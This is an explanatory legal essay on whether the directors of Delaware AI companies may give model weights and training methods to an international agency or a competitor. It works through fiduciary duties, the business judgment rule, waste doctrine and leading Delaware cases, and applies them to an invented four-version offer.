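# Corporate law limits on AI companies giving their technology away

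## What would be handed over, and which law governs the decision

A company's directors manage property that belongs to the corporation, and corporate law limits how far they may give it away. Under some proposals for governing advanced AI, the companies that own the leading systems would share them with rivals or place them under an international body. These proposals tend to rest on the assumption that the companies are legally free to do this. Whether they are depends on their directors' duties, which Delaware law governs for most of the leading US companies.

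The best-known precedent dates from June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous enough to threaten world security. The United States would give up its bombs and its know-how in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms, and the plan was never adopted. Corporate law did not limit the offer, because the US government had paid for the wartime bomb project and owned its secrets. Private firms such as DuPont had built and run some of the plants, but under government contract, and no stockholder had a claim on the bomb. A leading AI model in 2026 typically belongs to a corporation whose stockholders invested expecting a return.

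### What a company can transfer

The most compact thing a company could hand over is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, retrain it for other purposes and remove the safeguards its maker trained into it.

Training methods are the know-how used to produce the weights: how the company selects and prepares its data, its training code and settings, and the mistakes its engineers have learned to avoid. Unlike the weights, which give a recipient a single model, the methods would help it build new ones. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, so a serious transfer would probably involve lending staff as well as sending documents.

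Lawyers would call most of this material trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Both weights and methods can qualify for as long as the company guards them.

A company can also give access to a model without giving a copy. The recipient sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), and the weights stay on the company's machines. The company can monitor what the recipient does, set limits, and cut off access.

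In October 2025 OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set terms for the company's reorganisation and covers nearly the whole range of what could be handed over. It requires OpenAI's business arm to supply its nonprofit parent, on reasonable request and without payment, with advanced research, intellectual property, AI models, APIs and help from employees. Any arrangement for sharing research or intellectual property must, however, preserve the value of that intellectual property. The agreement is a weak precedent for a gift to an outsider, because the recipient is the parent that controls the company. The condition about value is still relevant, because an outright transfer of weights would have trouble meeting it.

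### What the giver keeps and what it loses

Unlike a company that hands over a factory, a company that hands over model weights still has them and can keep selling the model. However, it is no longer the only company able to offer that model, and a large part of the model's commercial value may depend on that exclusivity.

Suppose a company makes $30 billion a year in profit from a model that nobody else can offer, and that a competitor with the same weights would force prices down until the profit was $10 billion. Giving that competitor the weights would cost the stockholders $20 billion a year, even though copying the files costs almost nothing. The real loss would depend heavily on the recipient and the timing. An agency that ran the model only for safety research would take few customers, while a rival could take many. A model that its maker is about to replace is also worth much less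 than one that leads the market, so giving it away then would cost the stockholders less.

The loss is also hard to reverse. A contract can oblige the recipient to keep the weights confidential and delete them on demand, and a court can enforce it, but nobody can be certain that every copy is gone, and no order can make an engineer forget a training method. Under trade secret law, an owner who discloses a secret to someone with no duty to keep it generally loses legal protection. A transfer to one recipient under strict terms can avoid that result. If the recipient is an international agency with staff from dozens of countries, the terms have to bind many more people, and one leak may destroy the secret. Access through an API carries much less of this risk than delivering the weights, and directors can treat it as a trial that they may end, which they cannot do once the weights are delivered.

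### Why the state of incorporation matters

Each corporation in the United States is formed under one state's law, and its founders may choose a state where the company does no business. Courts apply that state's law to the corporation's internal affairs, including its directors' duties, wherever its headquarters are. OpenAI, for example, promised in its agreement with California to keep its headquarters there, but made the promise subject to its boards' fiduciary duties "under Delaware law".

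Delaware is a leading choice of state for incorporation, according to the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023). Five of the seven companies with the strongest US models are Delaware corporations. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) and Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), all quarterly reports to the US securities regulator, give Delaware as the state of incorporation. The exceptions are Microsoft, a Washington company according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), and the rocket maker SpaceX, which describes itself as a Texas corporation in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX is included because it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026.

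Two of the five Delaware companies, Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other affected people and a public benefit named in the charter, the founding document that a corporation files with the state. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs whose shares trade publicly or soon will. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI Group PBC runs OpenAI's business under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

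| Company | State of incorporation | Type | Date of the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Delaware | PBC | October 2026 |
| OpenAI Group | Delaware | PBC | October 2025 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Quarter to March 2026 |
| Meta | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Quarter to March 2026 |
| Amazon | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Quarter to March 2026 |
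| Microsoft | Washington | Ordinary corporation | Year to June 2026 |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Texas | Ordinary corporation | June 2026 |

Companies can change their state of incorporation. *The State of US Reincorporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) covers 16 companies that proposed such a change after the 2025 season of annual meetings, for reasons other than a merger. Ten of them wanted to leave Delaware. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved to Texas by written consent, without a shareholder vote. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc* lists 12 items for Meta's May 2026 annual meeting, and none is a move to another state.

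Washington law governs Microsoft's directors, and Texas law governs SpaceX's. Either may differ from Delaware law on the points that decide a case, so a conclusion about Delaware law is only a guide for these two companies.

### Who decides

The Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), which governs companies incorporated in Delaware, provides in section 141(a) that the business and affairs of a corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The Delaware Supreme Court has treated this rule as fundamental for decades. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) collected the court's statements of it, including that "directors, rather than shareholders, manage the business and affairs of the corporation".

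A chief executive who thinks the model should belong to the world cannot give it away on that belief alone, because an officer's authority comes from the board. Stockholders who think the same cannot ordinarily order the board to act, though they can elect different directors. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present can act for the board, so three directors on a board of nine could approve a transfer if only five attended. The board may also delegate the decision to a committee, except where the DGCL requires stockholder approval.

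Section 141(a) has two exceptions. One is for whatever the rest of the DGCL provides, which covers the major transactions on which stockholders must vote. The other is for the charter, which lets a company rearrange the board's powers and duties in advance. OpenAI Group has used the charter exception. Under the agreement with California, its charter must include a provision, consistent with section 141(a), that requires the board to consider only the company's mission when it decides questions of safety and security.

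But section 141(a) determines only who makes the decision. A board can have full power to sign a contract and still breach its duties by signing it, and most of the difficulty in giving technology away concerns those duties.

### Care and loyalty

Directors owe two fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The State of Delaware describes both in *The Delaware Way*.

The duty of care governs how directors reach a decision. They must inform themselves of what is material to it and critically review what management gives them. Courts look at how much time the directors had, what they reviewed, and whether they sought expert advice. For a proposed transfer of model weights, the material facts would surely include what exclusivity is worth, how well the recipient can protect the files, and what it could do with them. Few directors could work these out alone. Section 141(e) of the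 DGCL protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided that they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was chosen with reasonable care.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and not put a personal interest ahead of it. A director who owned a large stake in the competitor receiving the model would have an obvious conflict. Loyalty also requires directors to keep the company within its charter and the law, so they may not approve a transfer that US export controls forbid.

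The case is harder when a director gains nothing and wants to give the model away out of concern for humanity. This is not self-dealing, but directors owe the duty of loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and *The Delaware Way* says they should seek the lawful and ethical course that will produce the best outcome for the stockholders. A director acting with that motive may therefore fall short of the duty, at least in an ordinary corporation. In a PBC, directors must also weigh other interests.

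Lawyers distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is how strictly a court checks it. Under the duty of care, for instance, directors should act with reasonable diligence, but a Delaware court will typically find a breach only if they were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do. Review is more lenient because stockholders themselves would not want directors to avoid every risky decision for fear of a lawsuit. The business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and without a conflict, similarly limits how closely courts examine the merits of most decisions.

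Any legal argument about sharing AI should distinguish whether the directors should have shared it from whether a court would stop them or make them pay. A board might unwisely give away something valuable without a court doing either.

### An example offer

The legal tests are easier to compare when they all face the same facts. The following offer is invented. A listed Delaware company worth $1 trillion receives a proposal to hand over the weights of its best model, together with the methods it used to train it. The company would keep its own copy. The proposal comes in four versions:

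- (A) The company transfers the technology to an international agency for a fair fee.
- (B) It transfers the technology to the agency free, in return for binding commitments from rivals.
- (C) It transfers the technology to the agency free, with nothing in return.
- (D) It transfers the technology to one competitor free.

The company's size is realistic for late 2026. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a funding round that put OpenAI alone above that size.

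Version A is an unusual sale, and the argument would be mostly about the price. In version B the company gets commitments instead of money. These might be worth a great deal, for example if rivals agreed to hand over their own best models or to stop a race that was hurting everyone, but they might be worth very little if nobody could enforce them. The directors would have to value them without a market price. In version C the company gets nothing in return, so the argument would be about the directors' reasons for giving. Version D also brings in nothing and probably costs the company more than C, because the recipient could take its customers.

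For the same offer, the share of the $1 trillion that depends on exclusivity varies with the company's products and sources of profit. If this model is the company's only important product, the transfer could eliminate most of the value of the stockholders' shares. If a better model is three months from release, or most of the profit comes from advertising or cloud computing, the same files might account for a small fraction of the total.

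## How courts review a board's decision to share technology

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors who approved a transfer of model weights decided properly. A stockholder who sues over the transfer has to rebut that presumption, first with specific facts in the complaint and later with evidence.

Courts defer to directors because they do not think they are good at running companies. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Supreme Court of Delaware said that courts "do not measure, weigh or quantify directors' judgments" and do not even decide whether they are reasonable. It said that doing so would make judges into "super-directors". A suit therefore has to show that something was wrong with how or why the directors made the decision, unless the decision was so extreme that no rational person could have made it.

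### Directors who did not inform themselves

The best-known case of a board failing to prepare is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), which Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, proposed selling it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares traded at about $38. He arrived at $55 by working out what a buyer could finance with borrowed money, and he had no estimate of what the company was worth. In September 1980 he called the directors to a Saturday meeting without telling them the subject. They heard him speak for 20 minutes, saw no written terms or valuation, and approved the sale after about two hours. He signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

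The Supreme Court of Delaware held that the directors had been grossly negligent, although nobody accused them of dishonesty and several of them ran large companies. The premium over the market price did not show that $55 was fair, because the directors believed that the market undervalued the company. They also could not defend themselves by pointing to what the officers had told them, because a board may rely on a report in good faith but not blindly.

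A board that receives an offer for its best model would have even less evidence of the model's value than Trans Union's board had of its company's, because model weights have no quoted price. The court noted that Trans Union had faced no crisis or emergency, so a real emergency would probably excuse a quicker decision, though the directors would have to show that there was one.

Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care, and says a court would probably not do so on the same facts today. Delaware's legislature responded to the case by allowing exculpation clauses, which are now standard in corporate charters and free directors from such damages. Directors must still inform themselves, but the Supreme Court of Delaware held in *Brehm* that they need to consider only the material information reasonably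 available to them.

### Conflicts and bad faith

The presumption can also fail when directors have a personal interest in the transfer. If most of the directors who approve it own shares in the recipient, or depend on someone who does, a court will review the transfer much more strictly. According to Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, the standard of review may change if the board used an independent committee, made the deal conditional on a vote of disinterested stockholders, or did both. Without such steps, the directors may have to prove entire fairness, meaning that both the process and the price were fair.

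Bad faith is the more interesting problem for AI companies, because a director can act in bad faith without gaining anything. The leading case is *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006). Disney hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him after 14 months with a severance package worth about $130 million. Stockholders sued, but the directors won at trial, and the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld that result.

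On appeal, the court explained that bad faith covers intending to harm the company and consciously disregarding one's responsibilities, but not gross negligence alone. The examples it endorsed include a director who knowingly breaks the law, one who ignores a known duty to act, and one who deliberately pursues some aim other than the company's good.

A director who votes to give a model away for humanity's sake, while believing that this will damage the company, seems not to be acting in good faith. Exculpation would not help, because the statute does not let a charter excuse such acts. A director who sincerely thinks the transfer is good for both the world and the company is in a much better position.

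Stockholders must prove bad faith, and they rarely find a document in which a director admits to an improper purpose. Such evidence may be easier to find at AI companies, whose leaders often talk about humanity's interests. Courts take such statements seriously. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, ruled against craigslist's directors after they openly put the site's community ahead of its stockholders' wealth.

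### How weak a business reason can be

If the presumption stands, the court upholds the decision as long as it can be attributed to "any rational business purpose", a phrase the Delaware Supreme Court repeated in the Disney case. The purpose need not be strong. The usual example is *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois appeals court case about the Chicago Cubs baseball team, a Delaware corporation.

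By 1966 every other major league team played at night, and the Cubs had lost money on baseball for five years. William Shlensky, a 27-year-old lawyer who owned two shares, according to the Illinois Courts, sued to make the club install lights. Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the stock, thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would hurt the neighbourhood around the stadium. Shlensky alleged that Wrigley had admitted he did not care whether the club would gain financially, and that the other directors had gone along with him.

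The court dismissed the case anyway. It suggested its own reasons for the policy: a run-down neighbourhood might keep spectators away, and the club had a long-term interest in the value of its property. The judges said that the decision belonged to the directors and that the complaint showed no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest, but they did not say that the policy was right.

If a court will find a business reason for directors who seem not to have had one in mind, an AI company's board should have little trouble defending a decision to share a model. It could say that sharing would head off harsher regulation, or reduce the chance of a disaster that would turn customers against the whole industry. But *Shlensky* has limits as a precedent. It is an Illinois decision, so it does not bind Delaware courts, and it predates the Disney court's account of bad faith, under which Wrigley's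 alleged admission might be more damaging. Wrigley also declined a chance to earn more, rather than giving away something the company already had. And Shlensky did not even allege that night games would bring in more than they cost, whereas a stockholder who sued over the loss of a leading model could claim large damages.

### Waste and gifts

The remaining limit is waste. In *Brehm*, an earlier appeal in the Disney dispute, the Supreme Court of Delaware described waste as an exchange "so one sided that no business person of ordinary, sound judgment" could think the company had received adequate consideration. Consideration is what the company gets in return, such as money, services or a promise.

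A deal is not waste if the company received any substantial consideration and the directors judged in good faith that the deal was worthwhile, even if the price was poor or a court later thinks the risk was unreasonable. William Allen, then head of the Court of Chancery, compared waste in an honest deal by careful, disinterested people to the Loch Ness monster, because he doubted that it ever happens (*Steiner v. Meyerson*, 1995, excerpted in Open Casebook).

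A pure gift is the standard example of waste because courts defer to the directors' judgment of what a payment is worth, and a gift brings the company no payment. If a company sells an asset for what a stockholder considers too little, the directors can say that they valued the payment more highly, and a court will not reopen that judgment. The Supreme Court of Delaware said in *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979) that, as a matter of common sense, a transfer for no consideration is a gift or waste. Gifts to charity are an exception and have their own rules.

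Waste claims rarely succeed, but some do. Morris James's *Court Of Chancery Upholds Waste Claims* (2018) describes *Feuer v. Redstone*, in which a claim that CBS's directors had given away company money survived a motion to dismiss. CBS had kept paying its elderly chairman, Sumner Redstone, when he was allegedly too ill to do any work.

The law is less clear on whether a benefit counts if it does not come from the recipient. Suppose a company publishes software for free because it expects users to buy its chips. The users have promised nothing, so there is no consideration in the narrow sense. But the definition quoted in *Brehm* also refers to transfers that serve no corporate purpose, and this transfer plainly serves one. A Delaware court would probably accept the expected sales as an answer to a waste claim. However, most waste cases concern executives' pay and give little guidance on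 technology that a company gives to outsiders.

### Why a majority vote does not cure a gift

A board worried about a waste claim might ask the stockholders to approve the transfer, but their approval would help less than the board might expect. *Michelson* concerned Household Finance Corporation, whose directors had granted stock options to employees, including themselves. After the share price fell in 1974, the directors cancelled the old options and issued new ones with exercise prices $7 to $18 lower. A stockholder sued, and in 1977 a majority of the stockholders ratified the board's actions.

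The Supreme Court of Delaware distinguished voidable acts from void ones. An act is voidable if the directors took it in the company's interest but without authority, and a majority of properly informed stockholders can cure it. A gift or waste of assets is void, so a majority cannot cure it. The majority vote did shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff, who had to show that the company got too little for the options. This shift matters less to disinterested directors, because the business judgment rule already puts the burden on the stockholder.

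Only a unanimous stockholder vote can validate a gift of corporate property, a rule the court had already applied in *Kerbs v. California Eastern Airways* (1952). The vote must be unanimous because every stockholder has a share in the corporation that owns the property. A sole owner who approves a gift bears the whole loss, but a majority's approval also affects the minority, as Potter Anderson's *Espinoza v. Zuckerberg* notes in summarising a 2015 decision about Facebook. A unanimous vote is unattainable in a listed company with millions of stockholders.

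Some judges have doubted the rule. FindLaw's *Delaware Court Questions Need For Unanimous Shareholder Vote To Ratify Waste* describes a Court of Chancery opinion arguing that minority stockholders do not need the rule to protect them. If most of the disinterested stockholders know the facts and think a deal is sensible, it is hard to argue that no sensible person could. A large majority vote would therefore be useful evidence against a waste claim, but would not defeat the claim by itself.

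### What companies have given away

Companies that give valuable technology away usually have a commercial reason. In June 2014 Tesla, then a Delaware corporation, promised not to sue anyone who used its patents in good faith. (It has since moved to Texas, according to its annual report for 2025.) Elon Musk (2014) explained the promise partly by Tesla's mission of speeding up the move to sustainable transport, but there was also a business case. Musk saw petrol cars, not other electric cars, as Tesla's real competition, and Fortune's *Elon Musk offers Tesla's patents to everyone* (2014) covered the argument that Tesla too would gain from a common technology platform. MTLR's *Why Tesla Opened Its Patent Portfolio* (2014) suggested a further motive, building a market for Tesla's batteries.

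Tesla also gave away less than the headlines suggested. CPIP's *Tesla's New Patent Policy* (2014) pointed out that Tesla kept its patents. Under Tesla's text, the pledge is irrevocable but covers only electric vehicles and related equipment, and only parties "acting in good faith". The legal publisher Mondaq explains that a company loses this status if it asserts any of its own patents against others over electric-vehicle technology. Users therefore give up enforcing those patents in return, which makes the pledge look more like an exchange than a gift. Because patents are public documents, Tesla revealed no secrets by giving up the right to sue over them.

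Meta came closer to giving away a crown jewel. In 2023 it began letting outsiders download the weights of its Llama models, and in July 2024 it released its best model this way. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued at the time that a free release would not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. He also argued that Meta would benefit if the industry built on Llama instead of a rival's closed system. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so its largest competitors could not use the models without its consent. Meta has since turned to closed models with its Muse series.

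OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It presented them as a complement to its paid service, for customers who wanted to run a model on their own machines. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it did not release. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, as an American alternative to Chinese models. Amazon earns most of its money from retail and cloud computing, so it did not depend on selling access to Ergo.

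In December 2025, Anthropic donated a standard rather than a model. It gave the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data, to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic wanted a neutral organization to host the protocol, and a standard becomes more useful to its inventor as more companies adopt it.

None of these giveaways appears to have led to a suit against the directors for breach of fiduciary duty, though Tesla's stockholders did sue over its purchase of the solar company SolarCity and over Musk's pay. The lack of suits is what one would expect when a company can give a plausible business reason for a release and has kept what it mainly sells, but it does not prove that the releases were lawful. A company whose revenue comes from its best model could not claim to have kept what it mainly sells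 if it gave that model away.

### The example offer under the two tests

Version A, the sale to an international agency for a fair fee, is the easiest for the directors to defend. A substantial payment practically rules out a claim of waste, so a stockholder would have to challenge how the board decided. If the directors had a proper valuation and no conflicts of interest, the suit would probably fail, even if another board could have got twice as much.

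In version B, the rivals' commitments are the consideration. Suppose that losing exclusivity costs the company $100 billion, and that a binding agreement to slow the race lets it spend $30 billion a year less on computing for five years. A rational director could call that a good trade. The figures would be disputed, but courts leave such disputes to the board. The decision would be most open to challenge on whether the directors were adequately informed. If they never asked whether anyone could enforce the commitments, or what would happen if one rival cheated, they would have repeated the mistake of Trans Union's board.

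Version C looks like the standard example of waste, since the agency gives nothing back. The directors' best defense is that the company would benefit in some other way, such as through lighter regulation or a lower risk of a disaster that would ruin it along with everyone else. Judging by *Shlensky*, a court might accept this. But the argument gets harder to make as the gift gets bigger. A vague hope of goodwill could much more easily justify giving away a nearly obsolete model than one that supports half of a $1 trillion valuation. The directors would also face a claim of bad faith if they had said they were acting for humanity regardless of the effect on stockholders.

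Version D, a free transfer to one competitor, is the hardest to defend because it brings in nothing and helps the competitor take the company's customers. The directors might have a reason for it, for instance that the competitor is also a major customer and would build its products around the model, but they would need evidence. Without evidence, claims of waste and bad faith would both have a real chance of succeeding.

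### What the board should record

Much of a court's review would depend on what the directors knew and why they acted, so the minutes and supporting papers matter a great deal. They should show that the directors received the terms in advance and had time to question them, ideally at more than one meeting. They should also estimate what the company would lose, including in a worst case where the weights leak. In the Disney dispute, the board's pay consultant later admitted that nobody had added up the full cost of dismissing Ovitz. In *Brehm*, the Supreme Court of Delaware held that the directors could still rely on him, because the complaint gave no specific reason to doubt that they had done so in good faith. But the court called the case close, and a board giving away far more than $130 million should have the full cost calculated.

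The papers should also identify the experts, explain why the board chose them, and disclose any director's interest in the recipient. They should compare the transfer with cheaper ways to achieve the same goal, such as offering API access or releasing an older model.

Most importantly, the record needs to give the business reason in enough detail that someone could check it. A useful guide is the stricter test that Leahy (2017) proposed for companies' political spending in *Intermediate Scrutiny for Corporate Political Contributions*, because he thought managers could too easily invent a justification for it. Managers would have to show reasonable grounds for believing that the payment advances a specific interest of the company and that its size is reasonable for that purpose. Delaware courts have not adopted this test for gifts of technology, but a board that could pass it would face little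 risk under the business judgment rule. The reason given must also be the real one. If the minutes cite regulation but the directors wrote to each other only about saving the world, a stockholder will argue that the business reason was a pretext.

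## Whether an ordinary corporation may put the public ahead of its stockholders

A board that gives technology away needs a business reason, and it must be the directors' real reason. If directors of an ordinary corporation may treat public safety as a goal in its own right, they can give away a model for that purpose and say so. Otherwise, they must sincerely believe that giving it away helps the company and explain how.

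### Henry Ford's dividends

The oldest well-known authority is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). In the year to July 1916, the Ford Motor Company made almost $60 million in profit and could not build cars fast enough to meet demand. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the stock, nevertheless cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and said the company would stop paying the special dividends that had brought its stockholders $41 million since 1911. He wanted to use the money to double the factory and build an iron smelter. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the stock, sued for a dividend and an order stopping the expansion.

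In his written answer to the suit, Ford defended himself on business grounds, saying that low prices and a large cash reserve had made the company successful and would keep it so. His testimony was much less helpful to his case. The judges came away thinking he believed the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. The law professor M. Todd Henderson, whom Kawaguchi quotes, ranks it "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant".

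In Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not replace it with another. The court accepted incidental generosity, such as building a hospital for employees, but distinguished it from a general plan to benefit mankind at other people's expense. It upheld an order requiring Ford to pay a dividend of $19.3 million.

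However, the judges refused to block the expansion, because "judges are not business experts", and they left the price cut alone. The cut was Ford's largest gift to his customers, and by the judges' own estimate it gave up at least $48 million a year. One of their reasons for allowing it was that the company could raise the price again at any time. A board that had delivered its model weights to someone else could not reverse that decision at will.

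*Dodge* alone would be a weak basis for a general rule, because it is a Michigan decision that does not bind Delaware courts and it concerned an unusually rich company that was hoarding cash. But Delaware judges have since said much the same thing.

### The culture of craigslist

The courts answered this question most bluntly in a case about craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, kept almost all of its listings free and had little interest in making more money from it. In August 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the stock, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, and the two men owned the rest. In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and eBay refused.

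In January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as craigslist's directors, took several steps against eBay. One was a rights plan, or poison pill, under which other stockholders could buy new shares for almost nothing if anyone acquired too large a stake. The limit for an outside buyer was 15%, so eBay could no longer sell its whole stake to one purchaser. The two men said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to an owner who would charge users more.

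The Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the plan. It reviewed the plan as a takeover defense, which Delaware courts judge more strictly than an ordinary business decision, so the directors had to prove that they were responding reasonably to a real threat to the company. The court found that they had wanted to punish eBay for competing. It also rejected their stated reason as a matter of law, because it could not accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" did not try to maximize the company's economic value for its stockholders. The two men had chosen to form a for-profit corporation and had let eBay pay millions of dollars to become a stockholder. The court said the "Inc." in the company's name had to mean at least that the directors would promote the company's value for stockholders' benefit.

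The case limits directors less than those words suggest. The court did not tell craigslist to charge for its listings, and it said free listings were probably good for business because they drew the people paying advertisers wanted to reach. It also said that under the business judgment rule it would not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture would eventually benefit stockholders. But Newmark and Buckmaster had made no serious attempt to show such a benefit. The court added that if they had been the only stockholders, nobody would have been there to object.

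A disinterested board that shared a model with an international agency would probably get the more lenient review. A stockholder would then have to show bad faith, and the best evidence would be an admission like the one the craigslist directors made.

### Stockholders who own everything else too

In both of these cases the stockholders' interests conflicted with the public's. But most stockholders of a large listed company also own shares in hundreds of other companies, often through index funds. Suppose that sharing a dangerous technology costs its developer $100 billion and spares other listed companies $300 billion in damage. A stockholder who owns 1% of every listed company loses $1 billion on the developer and avoids losing $3 billion on the rest. By this reasoning, the directors would serve their stockholders by giving the technology away.

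James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, made a similar argument in the Court of Chancery. He alleged that Meta had pursued users' attention in ways that harmed teenagers' mental health, political debate and trust in vaccines, raising its own profits while damaging the wider economy. Institutions, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of its publicly traded shares. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled the company, had $67.6 billion in Meta stock and would gain even if the economy lost. McRitchie argued that this was a conflict of interest, so the directors had to prove their decisions entirely fair. The directors agreed that they ran Meta for the sake of its own value and said that the law required this.

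In *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*, Laster (2024) sided with the directors and dismissed the suit. He reasoned that stockholders entrust a board with the capital they put into one company, so the board's job is to make that company more valuable, whatever else the stockholders own. No Delaware court had stated this rule outright, but he found that many decisions depended on it. In a 1986 case, the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon lost because they had protected its noteholders during a sale. Most of those noteholders were probably still stockholders, since they had exchanged only some of their shares for the notes, but the Supreme Court of Delaware gave their interests as noteholders no weight. In merger cases, courts had not considered whether the seller's stockholders also owned shares in the buyer.

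Laster accepted that the harm companies do to outsiders is a serious problem, but he thought regulation should deal with it. Delaware has about a million people, and a company that disliked its social policies could incorporate in another state. He also warned that, under the theory, competing companies that all served the same diversified owners could raise the value of those owners' portfolios by producing less and charging more, which would leave the public worse off. A company that wants such a duty can write it into its charter.

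Under this ruling, the $300 billion in the example does not count, because the stockholders receive it as owners of other companies. The same would apply to version D of the offer, in which the company gives its model to a competitor. Many stockholders probably own shares in that competitor too and might roughly break even, but the directors could not justify the gift on that basis. *McRitchie* is a trial court decision, but Laster considered himself bound by the Supreme Court of Delaware, so another trial judge is unlikely to rule differently.

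### Strine against Stout

Scholars have argued for decades about whether these cases amount to a duty to maximize profit. Leo Strine, then Chief Justice of Delaware, argued in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015) that directors must, within the limits of their discretion, make stockholder welfare "their sole end", and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He thought that people who denied this were distracting reformers from better regulation, which would actually protect workers and the environment.

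The best-known opponent of this view was Lynn Stout, a law professor who thought the law imposes no general duty to maximize profit. In her essay *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (introduced in Legal History Blog's *Stout on Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford (1919)*, 2007), she challenged the main authority for such a duty. She called the court's sentence about profit an offhand remark that the decision did not need, and Rhee (2023) also calls it gratuitous. Stout later expanded the argument into a book, *The Shareholder Value Myth*. Bainbridge (2022), in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, credits her with influencing many of the scholars who now write about corporate purpose, but he thinks she was wrong. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that the sentence was part of the holding and is still good law.

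The text of *Dodge* partly supports both sides. In the sentence, the judges were answering an argument by Ford's lawyers that the directors' motives were irrelevant, so it was more than a passing remark. But the judges also calculated that the company would have nearly $30 million left even if it paid for the whole expansion at once. This alone seems enough to justify a dividend, whatever the directors' motives.

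The later cases are harder for Stout to explain. The craigslist directors lost partly because of what they were trying to achieve, and Laster's ruling depends on stockholder value being the goal. But her account fits what courts usually do. They let Ford keep his lower prices, craigslist keep its free listings, and the Chicago Cubs keep playing day games.

Henderson proposed a way to reconcile the two views in an abstract that appears in Legal History Blog's *Henderson, Everything Old is New Again* (2007). He treats maximizing stockholders' wealth as a standard of conduct, what directors ought to do, and says that the business judgment rule protects many decisions that fall short of it. On this reading, Strine is right about the duty, and Stout is right that courts seldom enforce it. This is probably the best description of Delaware law, if one adds that directors lose much of their protection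 when they admit to pursuing a different goal.

Delaware's judges have not softened their position since. Court of Chancery judge Lori Will said in a 2025 speech that interests other than those of stockholders "can be a means, but not an end". In *Back to Basics*, Will (2026) argues that this is because directors who could excuse a loss to stockholders by pointing to a benefit for someone else could justify almost anything, and no court could hold them to account.

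Lipton (2025), in *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy*, is more sceptical. She describes the focus on stockholders as a compromise meant to keep politics out of business, and argues that it has failed. The compromise depends on regulation and markets making harmful conduct expensive, so that a company seeking profit will also behave well. She reads the Delaware judges' insistence on stockholder wealth as "something like a cry for help", an admission that corporate law cannot control corporations and that someone else must. If she is right, the case for the rule is weakest where a technology is dangerous and not yet adequately regulated. But that is an argument for changing the law, and a board that acted as if the law had already changed would be taking a large risk.

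### One transfer, two explanations

Two companies could give the same model to the same agency on the same terms and face different legal risks because their boards had different reasons. If the first board concludes that the transfer will prevent a licensing law that would cost the company more than the model is worth, it will probably win if a stockholder sues. The second board concludes that the transfer will hurt the company but approves it because humanity would be safer, and that reasoning would support a stockholder's claim against it. In *McRitchie*, Laster observed that directors who deliberately pursue the wrong objective may be acting in bad faith, so exculpation might not protect them from damages.

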